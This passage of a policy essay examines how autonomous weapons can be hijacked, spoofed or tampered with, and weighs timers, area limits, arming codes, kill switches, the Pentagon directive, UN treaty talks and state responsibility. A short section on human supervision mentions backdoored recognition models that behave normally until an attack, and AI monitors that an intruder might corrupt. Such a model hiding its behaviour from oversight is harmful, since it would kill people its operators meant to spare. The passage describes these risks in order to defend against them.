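The fastest drift that Park and Yoo's autopilot failed to detect in their tests was 20 centimetres a second, which requires a margin of about 5.8 kilometres after eight hours. A drift of 4 metres a second requires almost 29 kilometres after two hours. A margin that wide could put many targets near the border off limits. Better inertial sensors or terrain images would improve navigation and also make the forbidden area more practical by narrowing the margin.

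### Time limits and late arming

A clock is harder to spoof than a position sensor. A spoofer can falsify the time in satellite signals but cannot alter a timer that runs on the weapon's own quartz clock, which may gain or lose a second or two a day. When the timer runs out, the weapon can disarm itself without a communications link or a position fix.

A time limit has to be short to help. The 20 corrupted drones in the earlier example ran out of missiles after two hours and 80 wrong strikes, so a two-hour limit would have prevented none of those strikes. A half-hour limit would have cut them to 20, but would also have left the drones little time to find real targets.

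Producers can also delay arming. Many munitions stay unarmed for a short time after launch to protect the people who fired them, and a longer delay protects everyone along the early part of the route. If a drone flies at 180 kilometres an hour towards a target 100 kilometres away and arms only for the last 5 kilometres, its warhead is inactive for about the first 31 minutes. A hijacker who turned it round after ten minutes would bring it back over its launch site before the warhead could arm.

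If a weapon arms when its satellite receiver shows it is near the target, a spoofer can make it arm early. If it relies only on a timer, it will arm on schedule wherever it is. Requiring both is safer, provided the timer is on a separate circuit in the fuse, where someone who controls the main computer can't change it.

A disarmed drone can still kill people when it crashes. A 200-kilogram drone that hits the ground at 180 kilometres an hour has about as much energy as a 1.5-tonne car travelling at 65 kilometres an hour, and its fuel may also burn. The crash would do far less harm than a large warhead can, but the danger is a reason to choose where the drone comes down.

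### Making a lost weapon harmless

A weapon can also neutralise itself by permanently disabling its fuse without setting off the warhead. This is safer for people nearby than self-destruction, but it leaves more for an enemy to study or reuse. The mechanism can also fail. If it works 99 per cent of the time, 10,000 lost weapons will include about 100 live ones, and nobody can tell from a distance which ones they are.

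Designers need to consider what should make a weapon disarm or destroy itself as carefully as how it does so. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher, proposed safety rules for autonomous weapons, partly to deal with attacks that an enemy causes through tampering or deception. Under one rule, a weapon disarms itself if it can no longer move or if people who are not hostile capture it. Under others, it destroys itself if it can no longer move or if the enemy captures it.

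Nobody appears to have tested the proposal, and its rules conflict. A weapon that breaks down meets the conditions for both disarming and self-destruction. Musandu's design cancels conflicting actions and waits for new sensor data, so the weapon might do neither. The weapon also has to judge whether its captors are hostile, but an intruder may already have corrupted that judgement. A simpler rule, such as always disarming when the weapon stops moving, would be easier to check.

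### Arming codes on nuclear weapons

The best-known arming codes protect American nuclear weapons. A permissive action link (PAL) is a device in or attached to such a weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. *Stealing the Sword*, a 2007 study for RAND by Bonomo, Bergamo and colleagues on keeping advanced weapons from terrorists, treats PALs as the closest existing model for protecting conventional weapons. A well-designed PAL can disable its weapon permanently, and defeating one doesn't help a thief defeat another.

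Short codes can be strong if the device limits the number of attempts. With a six-digit code and ten attempts before the weapon locks, a thief who guesses at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the code. A PAL must also resist someone who opens it and tries to connect the warhead directly.

PALs suit nuclear weapons because the weapons are relatively few and under guard, and the codes can be kept far away until a political leader decides to use the weapons. Ukraine's forces used thousands of FPV drones a day in 2025. Soldiers launching that many drones would have to keep the codes with them, and an enemy who overran their position could capture both. RAND's study also found that soldiers would not accept elaborate authorisation for each use of a weapon on the battlefield.

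Codes also stop protecting a weapon from hijacking in flight once the operator has entered them, unless the weapon needs a new one later. A producer could instead make each code valid only for a particular area and period, so that it authorizes a single mission.

### RAND's plan for a guided mortar

RAND's study tried to adapt the idea to a weapon that soldiers use in large numbers. It examined several portable weapons, including sniper rifles and anti-tank missiles, and identified future mortars with GPS-guided shells as the greatest concern. Terrorists already knew how to use mortars, and a guided one could hit a specific target from far outside a guarded area.

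The researchers proposed keeping the weapons switched off until they reached a forward location, where an authorised device would switch on a whole batch. The weapons would then work normally for a set time or within a set area before switching themselves off, so soldiers would not have to enter a code before each shot. A stolen guided shell fired without authorisation would fly like an ordinary unguided one. It could still do harm, but it would lack the accuracy that made the new weapon especially dangerous.

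A thief also wouldn't know exactly when or where the guidance would stop working, and RAND expected this uncertainty to deter terrorists. In RAND's *International Cooperation Needed to Keep Terrorists from Gaining Advanced Weapons* (2007), Bonomo accepted that terrorists might defeat the controls, but said this would take considerable effort and would probably leave them with unreliable weapons.

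That argument is much weaker against a state. RAND designed its controls to guard against individuals and groups with limited support, because stronger protection would have cost more. A government can examine chips with electron microscopes and test many captured weapons until it understands the controls. RAND also recommends building in such controls from the beginning, because those added later are easier to bypass.

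Soldiers have their own reason to object, because a mistake in authorising a batch could make the weapons fail in battle. RAND describes a risk to soldiers if a weapon doesn't work and a risk to civilians elsewhere if a stolen one does. An army that decides alone will probably give more weight to the first risk, although soldiers bear both if the weapon could be turned on its own users.

### Zittrain's case for kill switches

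In 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and enough American-supplied equipment, including tanks and helicopters, for three army divisions. It used some of this equipment to take a strategic dam. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, argued in Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* that it was time to consider equipping such weapons with a way to disable them remotely. He pointed out that iPhone thefts had fallen sharply after Apple introduced a similar feature.

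The obvious design is a weapon that works until it receives an order to shut down. Zittrain suggested instead that a weapon expire on a set date unless it receives a coded renewal from a satellite. Owners would renew their weapons routinely and stop renewing any that an enemy had stolen.

A thief can keep a weapon working by jamming its stop command. If the weapon instead needs regular renewals to keep working, jamming makes it expire, so an enemy could jam the renewals to disable the owner's weapons. A longer renewal period, *T*, makes this harder because the enemy has to block the signal for up to *T*, but it also lets a stolen weapon keep working for up to *T*.

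A week between renewals may be reasonable for a tank, because few jammers could cut it off from satellites for that long, and ISIS held its captured tanks for much longer. But a week is too long for a drone that an enemy hijacks during an eight-hour flight. Its renewals would have to come every few minutes, and jammers can easily cause gaps of that length. Kill switches are therefore much better suited to captured equipment than to weapons hijacked in flight.

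Kill switches also need a communications link, which many weapons lack. When Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* raised this problem, Zittrain replied that remotely piloted drones already communicate with distant bases, and that the technology used to direct them securely might also work for kill switches. That technology doesn't help with a drone that has no antenna.

Zittrain recognised that an enemy might trigger the kill switch. Authentication can block a forged command, but someone who steals the right key could disable a whole fleet during a battle. Giving each small batch of weapons its own key would limit the loss, and the system could require two people in different places to approve each command. The switch should also act on a separate circuit that cuts power to the fuse, because an intruder who controls the weapon's main computer could make that computer ignore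 the command.

The simplest arrangement is for the army that received the weapons to control the kill switch, but Zittrain also considered leaving control with the supplying government or the United Nations Security Council. If the supplier kept control, buyers would depend on it to keep their weapons working, and many would probably go elsewhere. Zittrain also warned that governments reassured by a kill switch might export more weapons, which would leave the world worse off if enemies then learned to bypass the switch.

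### Alleged switches in the F-35 and real limits on Starshield

Buyers' distrust became public in March 2025, when tension between the United States and its allies revived rumours that the F-35, an American fighter flown by many countries, had a kill switch. The Defense Post reports that Joachim Schranzhofer, head of communications at the German arms company Hensoldt, said the kill switch might be "more than just a rumor". He gave no details, but suggested that the United States could ground foreign F-35s by blocking software updates.

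The Pentagon's F-35 office said the aircraft has no kill switch, Breaking Defense reported. No public evidence contradicts this, but the United States may still have other ways to control exported F-35s. Fortune (2025) explains that the aircraft needs frequent American-controlled upgrades to operate in combat, so delays could leave a fleet unable to fly. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argues that a supplier can disable an advanced weapon by ending support, although this takes longer than using a switch.

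The rumours added to doubts about expensive orders. According to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*, Canada had signed a contract for 88 F-35s and Germany planned to buy 35. A labour representative at the German unit of Airbus, another aircraft maker, urged the German government to cancel. Airbus's workers might gain from a cancellation, but a buyer still has reason to worry. Proving that millions of lines of code contain no hidden switch would be very difficult, and publishing the code would help enemies look for flaws.

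In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said it was possible to "jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone", meaning that its owners could bypass the manufacturer's software restrictions. TWZ found that he had not explained how, and The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) called the claim impossible to verify from outside. If Tuinman was right, the producer's restrictions could also fail against an enemy who captured the aircraft.

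On 14 October 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, reported that Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, had stopped working on Ukrainian drones flying faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. In The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026), Beskrestnov says that Ukraine received no warning and that the limit disrupted several missions. Jet-powered drones and other fast aircraft could no longer use the service.

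*'We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, the Ukrainian government and the White House gave conflicting explanations for the limit. It lasted ten days, and nobody in Washington would say who had ordered it. *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the limit had returned by 12 November. The limit applied to a communications service, but on some missions it had an effect similar to that of a kill switch in a weapon, and it gives buyers a concrete reason to fear a switch that someone else controls.

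### How the limits perform against four attacks

A producer can compare these measures by asking what information each one depends on and whether the attacker can change it:

| Limit | False orders | False positions | Misread targets | Planted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated software | Blocks orders without a valid key, but not orders sent with a stolen one | No protection | No protection | Confines the code, unless it is in the trusted part |
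| Area limit | Blocks attacks outside the area if radio orders can't enlarge it | Fails if the false position is in a permitted place | Confines mistakes to the area | Works if the code can't reach the check |
| Time limit | Works if radio orders can't extend it | Works with an internal clock | Leaves less time for mistakes | Works if the timer is separate |
| Late arming | Protects the early part of the route | Works with a timer, but may fail if position alone triggers arming | Protects people along the early part of the route | Works if the fuse is separate |
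| Arming code | Stops a hijacker from arming the weapon, but doesn't help once it is armed | No protection once armed | No protection once armed | Works before arming if the code can't reach the lock |
| Kill switch | Works if the owners notice in time and have a link | Same, but the owners may see the false position too | Same, if someone recognises the mistake | Works if the code can't block the command |

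HACMS provides strong experimental evidence for the first row, at least for planted code and radio attacks. The claims in the other rows mostly follow from how the measures work, since the sources describe no comparable attack tests.

Attacks that give the weapon a false position or make it misread a target are the hardest to contain, because its software may be working exactly as designed. A separate timer is the only measure in the table that limits the damage from all four attacks and works without a link. The timer is cheap, but it can't protect anyone near the weapon before it expires, so producers should combine it with an area limit that uses at least two independent ways of finding the weapon's position.

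### What a human supervisor can add

A supervisor may have information that the weapon's software lacks, such as the recent arrival of a friendly unit in the area. But the supervisor often relies on the weapon's own camera and position data. If a spoofer has shifted the drone's reported position, the supervisor's map will be wrong too. Radar or a second drone can provide an independent view.

A supervisor often has little time to stop an attack. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 10 seconds. If the supervisor needs 6 seconds to examine the target and the order to stop takes 1 second to arrive, it arrives with 3 seconds to spare. If two drones begin their attacks together and the supervisor checks them one after the other, the second order arrives after 13 seconds, which is too late. At 500 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the distance in 3.6 seconds, so the supervisor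 could not stop even one.

Requiring approval before an attack works better than relying on a veto. If the supervisor is slow or the link fails, the drone keeps circling or disarms, and the army lets a target escape instead of killing its own soldiers. But an enemy can then stop the attack by jamming the link. Armies turned to autonomous weapons partly to avoid that problem, so they may be reluctant to require approval for every target. They could still require it near their own troops and allow autonomous attacks farther away, although this again depends on the drone calculating its position correctly.

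Feldman and colleagues suggest that soldiers direct the weapons while separate operators monitor how the recognition models behave. A second AI system would learn from these operators during training and operations, and would supervise the weapon when contact is lost. This could catch some strange behaviour, but the second system would lack information about anything that changed after the link failed. An intruder might also have corrupted it, particularly if it runs on the same computer as the recognition models.

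They therefore add a fail-safe that uses ordinary rule-based software. It would take over if the weapon behaved oddly or had gone too long without human supervision, and might withdraw the weapon from the battle. The time limit is the more dependable trigger, because a backdoor can make a model behave normally until the attack. The weapon should disarm before it withdraws, so that it doesn't carry a live warhead back towards its own side.

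If a drone has no antenna, people can supervise it only before launch, when someone chooses its operating area, expiry time and target types. A second person should check these settings on a separate device before take-off, because an intruder may have altered the device that loaded them.

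## Military rules, treaty talks and legal responsibility

Timers, area limits and separated software cost money and can hinder soldiers, so a producer may leave them out unless someone requires them. The United States has had written rules against the takeover of autonomous weapons since 2012. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons, so lawyers must use older rules to work out who is responsible when an enemy sends one into the wrong country.

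### How the American directive changed in 2023

The original Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense issued in November 2012, required weapons to be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". That phrase fits a hijacked radio link better than it fits spoofing, because a drone that has been fed a false position still obeys its operator's orders.

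The U.S. Department of Defense's January 2023 version refers instead to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". Jamming and spoofing clearly count as interference, so the new wording covers denial and diversion as well as redirection. However, it no longer names the worst case, that someone else might take command of the weapon. Under the 2012 text, engineers had to consider that possibility.

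Both versions of the Pentagon directive require anti-tamper measures and protection against hackers, which should match the harm that a takeover or interference could cause. Neither version gives numbers, such as the highest acceptable chance of a takeover or how long a red team must attack the weapon before it passes. The directive refers engineers to other Pentagon documents for the technical standards.

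| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and geographic area |
| If the weapon can't keep within them | Stop, or "seek" human input | Stop, or "obtain" operator input |
| Trained models | No separate requirement | Must withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on drones must not pick new targets | No separate rule |

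The small change from "seek" to "obtain" is useful because a jammed drone can request instructions without receiving any. The old rule on lost communications largely survives in another form. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, which senior officials must normally approve under the 2023 text.

A passage from the 2012 directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), already listed spoofing, decoys and supply-chain tampering as causes of failure. Under the 2023 definition, the Pentagon has to minimise failure by reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than by making them as rare as possible. The definition doesn't specify an acceptable level, so officials can approve a weapon that they know an enemy might divert.

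Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. He also noted that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

### Who approves a weapon

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before soldiers can use it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. A working group of lawyers, testers and other specialists supports the officials.

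At the first review, the officials check that the design includes anti-tamper measures and cybersecurity, and that the test plans allow for enemy action. At the second, they check that these protections are in place and that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its data or surroundings. They must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. But an unmodified weapon does not automatically get a new review when an enemy invents a new kind of spoofing. The armed service that owns the weapon is supposed to notice the new spoofing and decide whether to test the weapon again.

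Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles. The 2023 text extended the exemption to supervised systems that protect deployed drones. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical means against equipment, such as electronic jamming, are also exempt. All of these weapons must still meet the directive's security requirements, but the three officials don't check that they do. A Patriot battery defending a base would probably be exempt, even though Patriots shot down two friendly jets in 2003.

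The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 text did not allow this waiver to cover the legal review. The 2023 text omits that restriction, but a separate paragraph still requires a legal review of every weapon.

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed drones or to software that is not part of a weapon, so it doesn't cover an unarmed scout drone that reports false targets to armed ones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. An intruder may find that software easier to reach than the drones it directs, which strengthens the case for reviewing it. For exports, the directive relies on existing rules about sharing technology and doesn't require a check on whether the buyer can keep the weapon secure.

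### The update ordered in 2026

The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had last updated the directive in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September. In July, Just Security described the update as pending. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

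The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) could lead to the 2023 directive being either loosened or tightened. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI, which might shorten reviews. But it also tells them to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That goes further than the directive, which only asks producers to reduce such risks to an acceptable level.

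The memorandum says agencies should achieve this "through contractual clauses or other means". A contract can forbid a supplier from keeping a kill switch or changing a model without permission, but it does not bind enemy hackers, so protection against them depends entirely on the "other means". The memorandum also sets a 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing AI for national security, but those methods may remain classified.

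Reviewers may soon have many more weapons to examine. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and robots to start operating by 1 October 2027, with a mission to build cheap unmanned systems rapidly. If the two rounds of approval slow the command down, its commanders will have a reason to ask for waivers. Congress may also set rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved some, but a panel's approval does not make them law.

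### British, NATO, Chinese and Russian positions

British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" of military AI, and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Both phrases are about the role of people and don't mention tampering. NATO's 2021 AI strategy does urge members to protect their military AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage, but it doesn't set a test that a weapon has to pass.

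In 2022, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. These would be lethal, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A hijacked weapon could appear to its owners to have many of these traits, but the proposal concerns how a state designs a weapon, so one with a stop command would be acceptable even if an enemy could easily jam the command.

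Russia argues that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons, and that any talks must weigh humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. If that view prevails, each producer will decide for itself how well to protect its weapons.

### From the 2019 principle to the draft treaty text

The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members set up the expert group on autonomous weapons in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, states developing or acquiring these weapons should consider physical security and other safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", as well as the risk of terrorists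 getting hold of them.

The principle is not binding, and a state can "consider" a safeguard and then reject it. But the group works by consensus, so the United States and Russia both accepted hijacking as a proper subject for the talks.

The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) contains no clause on hacking or spoofing, but some of its measures would reduce the harm a hijacked weapon could do. It says states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It also says they should be able to deactivate a weapon in time, or give it a way to destroy or disable itself. A drone with no antenna could meet that last requirement with a timer that shuts it down. However, the draft only recommends these measures, and an area limit fails if the weapon is misled about its position.

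Under another clause in the draft, the system should not be able to change its mission significantly "without human intervention". The drafters were thinking of machine learning, which might alter a weapon's behaviour during use. But an enemy who replaces the list of targets is also human, so the clause, read literally, does not cover hijacking. Negotiators could fix this by requiring "authorised human intervention".

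The draft would also prohibit using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". A state could argue that this rules out using a drone with no protection against spoofing in a region where spoofing is common. Opponents could answer that the clause is about what the weapon does by design, and that nobody can anticipate everything an enemy might do to it. The current text doesn't settle the disagreement.

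UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised version of the draft from June 2026. The group adopted its final report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the result a first step towards possible treaty talks and reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a definition. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report left out some of the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

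The Red Cross recommended adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule restricting the others to objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). A tank is military by nature, but a petrol station becomes a military target only if an army uses it. Neither proposal mentions hacking, but the second would offer some protection against it. A weapon trained to attack only tanks would find few targets if an enemy diverted it over an ordinary town, whereas one trained to attack fuel storage tanks might find several.

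### The November 2026 review conference

The conference that would decide what to do with the report opened in Geneva on 16 November. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the proposal Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru made in October, under which states would negotiate for 15 days in each of the next two years and complete a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries had asked for a faster schedule, with 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027.

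Neither proposal succeeded. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the group has finished drafting it.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so the other delegations carried on informally, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two European diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and voluntary parts. The states that wanted a treaty softened their demands in the final hours because they feared getting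 nothing. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate. A count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, suggests that most governments wanted more. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. But under the consensus rule, a single country can block a decision that all the others support.

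These talks are therefore unlikely to produce a binding rule on hijacking before 2028, but states might agree more easily on a voluntary one. Russia and the United States have both accepted the 2019 principle, and each has its own reasons to fear that an enemy will hijack its weapons. Neither would give anything up if that principle were restored to the text.

### A drone diverted onto a neutral town

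Until states agree on more specific rules, the general rules on state responsibility apply. The UN's International Law Commission set them out in 2001, and courts accept most of them as customary law. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop the breach and make full reparation for the harm.

Suppose a state at war launches an armed drone at an enemy port. The enemy transmits false satellite navigation signals to protect the port. The drone turns, crosses a border and explodes in a town in a neutral country, killing four people.

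The enemy's soldiers did the spoofing, so their conduct is legally attributable to the enemy state. Proving that they did it may be much harder, as Latvia and Estonia found when Ukrainian drones strayed across their borders in 2026. The enemy state's responsibility then depends on what its operators intended or knew. If they picked the town as the target, their state is responsible as if it had fired a missile there, and the operators may have committed a war crime by deliberately attacking civilians.

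If the operators only wanted to save the port, lawyers could disagree about whether they carried out an attack. On one view, spoofing a drone is like shooting down a missile. Wreckage may fall on someone, but the defender has not attacked that person and only has to take constant care to spare civilians. On another view, a defender who sends a live warhead across a border has carried out an attack, whatever the purpose. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians, gives this view some support because it defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence".

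The Tallinn Manual, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, suggests a test that could bridge the two views. It treats a cyber operation as an attack if those responsible could reasonably expect it to injure people or damage objects. Under this test, the first spoofed drone to cross the border might be an accident, but the tenth would not, because the people doing the spoofing could by then expect the harm. They would have to consider whether they could shoot the drones down or push them out to sea.

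The user may also be legally responsible, because its weapon killed people in a country that was not at war. Under a 1907 Hague convention, neutral territory is inviolable, and on a strict reading the user must pay compensation regardless of why the drone arrived. On 1 April 1944, American bombers that had lost their way hit the Swiss town of Schaffhausen and killed 40 people. The United States apologised and paid compensation, although the attack on Switzerland was unintended. That precedent supports the neutral state's claim but does not settle it, since governments sometimes pay to preserve good relations without accepting a legal duty.

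The user's best defence is force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible for a state to meet its obligation. The Commission's examples include an aircraft that goes out of control and enters another country's airspace. The defence fails if the state's conduct helped cause the situation or the state had accepted the risk. A user that knew about the spoofing and still sent drones with unprotected civil receivers along the border would probably lose. It would have a much better case if the drones had carried inertial checks and timers and had flown far from the border. Even if the defence succeeds, the user may still have to compensate the victims.

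The user may owe a warning as well. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships from mines in its waters. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but found that Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. A state that loses contact with an armed drone near a border also knows of a danger that others do not know about. The comparison is imperfect, because Albania's duty came from its control over its waters.

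Both states can be responsible, and the neutral country could then claim from either, though it could not collect more than its total loss. In practice it might claim from the state that used the drone, which is easier to identify from the wreckage and may have friendly relations with it. If another state produced the drone, that state would normally share responsibility for assisting a wrongful act only if it knew the relevant circumstances, for example because it sold the drone while hiding a flaw that it knew would send it off course.

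The UN expert group's draft says that states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions and cannot transfer that responsibility to machines. The user therefore cannot blame the drone's software, but the draft doesn't help divide responsibility between the user and an enemy who interfered with the drone.

### What weapon reviews and precautions require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it carries out legal reviews under its own rules.

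A traditional review considers the weapon's normal or expected use. States don't have to foresee every way someone might misuse it, because almost any weapon can be misused. On this reasoning, a review can ignore hijacking because it is the enemy's wrongdoing. The opposing argument is that interference has become part of normal use. Ukraine and Russia jam or spoof satellite signals on a huge scale, so a reviewer who assumes that the signals are genuine is not examining how the weapon will operate. For long-range drones, the second argument seems better, at least for kinds of interference the reviewer already knows about, but it is weaker for a backdoor that nobody has discovered.

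The draft treaty text would add reviews of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies or attacks targets. Armies that retrain their models every few weeks would then need frequent reviews, and some would probably try to define their updates as insignificant.

The duty of precaution applies to each attack. Under Article 57 of the protocol, planners must do everything feasible to verify their targets and choose means and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as possible. They must call off an attack if the target turns out to be wrong. "Feasible" means practically possible under the circumstances, including military considerations.

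Some safeguards are more feasible than others. An authentication tag adds a few bytes to each order, so an army can hardly claim it was impractical. An antenna that cancels false signals might be too expensive for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars. Rerouting later drones after the first has crossed a border requires no extra equipment, though it may expose them to more air defences. If the weapon has no radio link, planners have to do all their checking before launch.

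It is less clear whether a state breaches this duty by buying poorly protected weapons. Article 57 is mainly about a commander's choice among the weapons available. On that reading, a government could escape responsibility by giving its commanders only poorly protected weapons. The obligation to review new weapons would be the natural way to prevent this, but only if reviewers treat hijacking as part of expected use.

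### Hijacking as an argument for and against a ban

In a 2017 open letter to the UN talks, more than a hundred founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk, warned of weapons "hacked to behave in undesirable ways". This risk gives supporters of a ban a practical argument as well as their moral ones. Nobody can show that a weapon is impossible to hack, and one shared flaw could let an attacker take over hundreds of weapons at once. A ban would also rule out weapons that a hijacker can redirect with a single false order.

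The ban would not cover most of the known cases, which weakens this argument. The Shaheds that flew into Belarus and the captured Vampires that Russia says it reused did not need to select their own targets. A ban might even make some takeovers easier, because a piloted drone depends on a radio link for its whole flight. An enemy who captures a piloted drone could also load autonomous software onto it. Supporters of a ban can fairly answer that autonomy makes a larger disaster possible, even if it has played little part in the incidents so far.

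Supporters of regulation want to keep the weapons but limit them. Their case draws on the measures in the UN draft, which reduce the damage a weapon can do no matter who controls it. These measures would also protect a producer's own soldiers, so an army might accept regulation more readily than a ban.

Enforcement is the obvious weakness. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a drone's timer works or whether an operator can extend its permitted area by radio, and few producers would let foreign inspectors read their code. Careful states might therefore accept real burdens while careless ones only claimed to comply. Accident investigations would provide some check, since wreckage can show whether a drone had a timer at all.

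Defenders of autonomy can argue that the risk of hijacking favors it, because only a weapon with no radio link is immune to hijacking by radio, and heavy jamming makes links unreliable anyway. They can also argue that no treaty is needed, because every army already has the best possible reason to stop its weapons from attacking its own troops.

The first point is incomplete, because owners who cut the link can't recall the weapon. The second is stronger, but an army's interest in its own safety has not always led to good security. American testers took control of weapons in development with fairly simple tools, although the Pentagon had strong reasons to prevent it. The people who decide how much to spend on a drone's safeguards are also not the ones killed if it is diverted and comes down in a neutral town.
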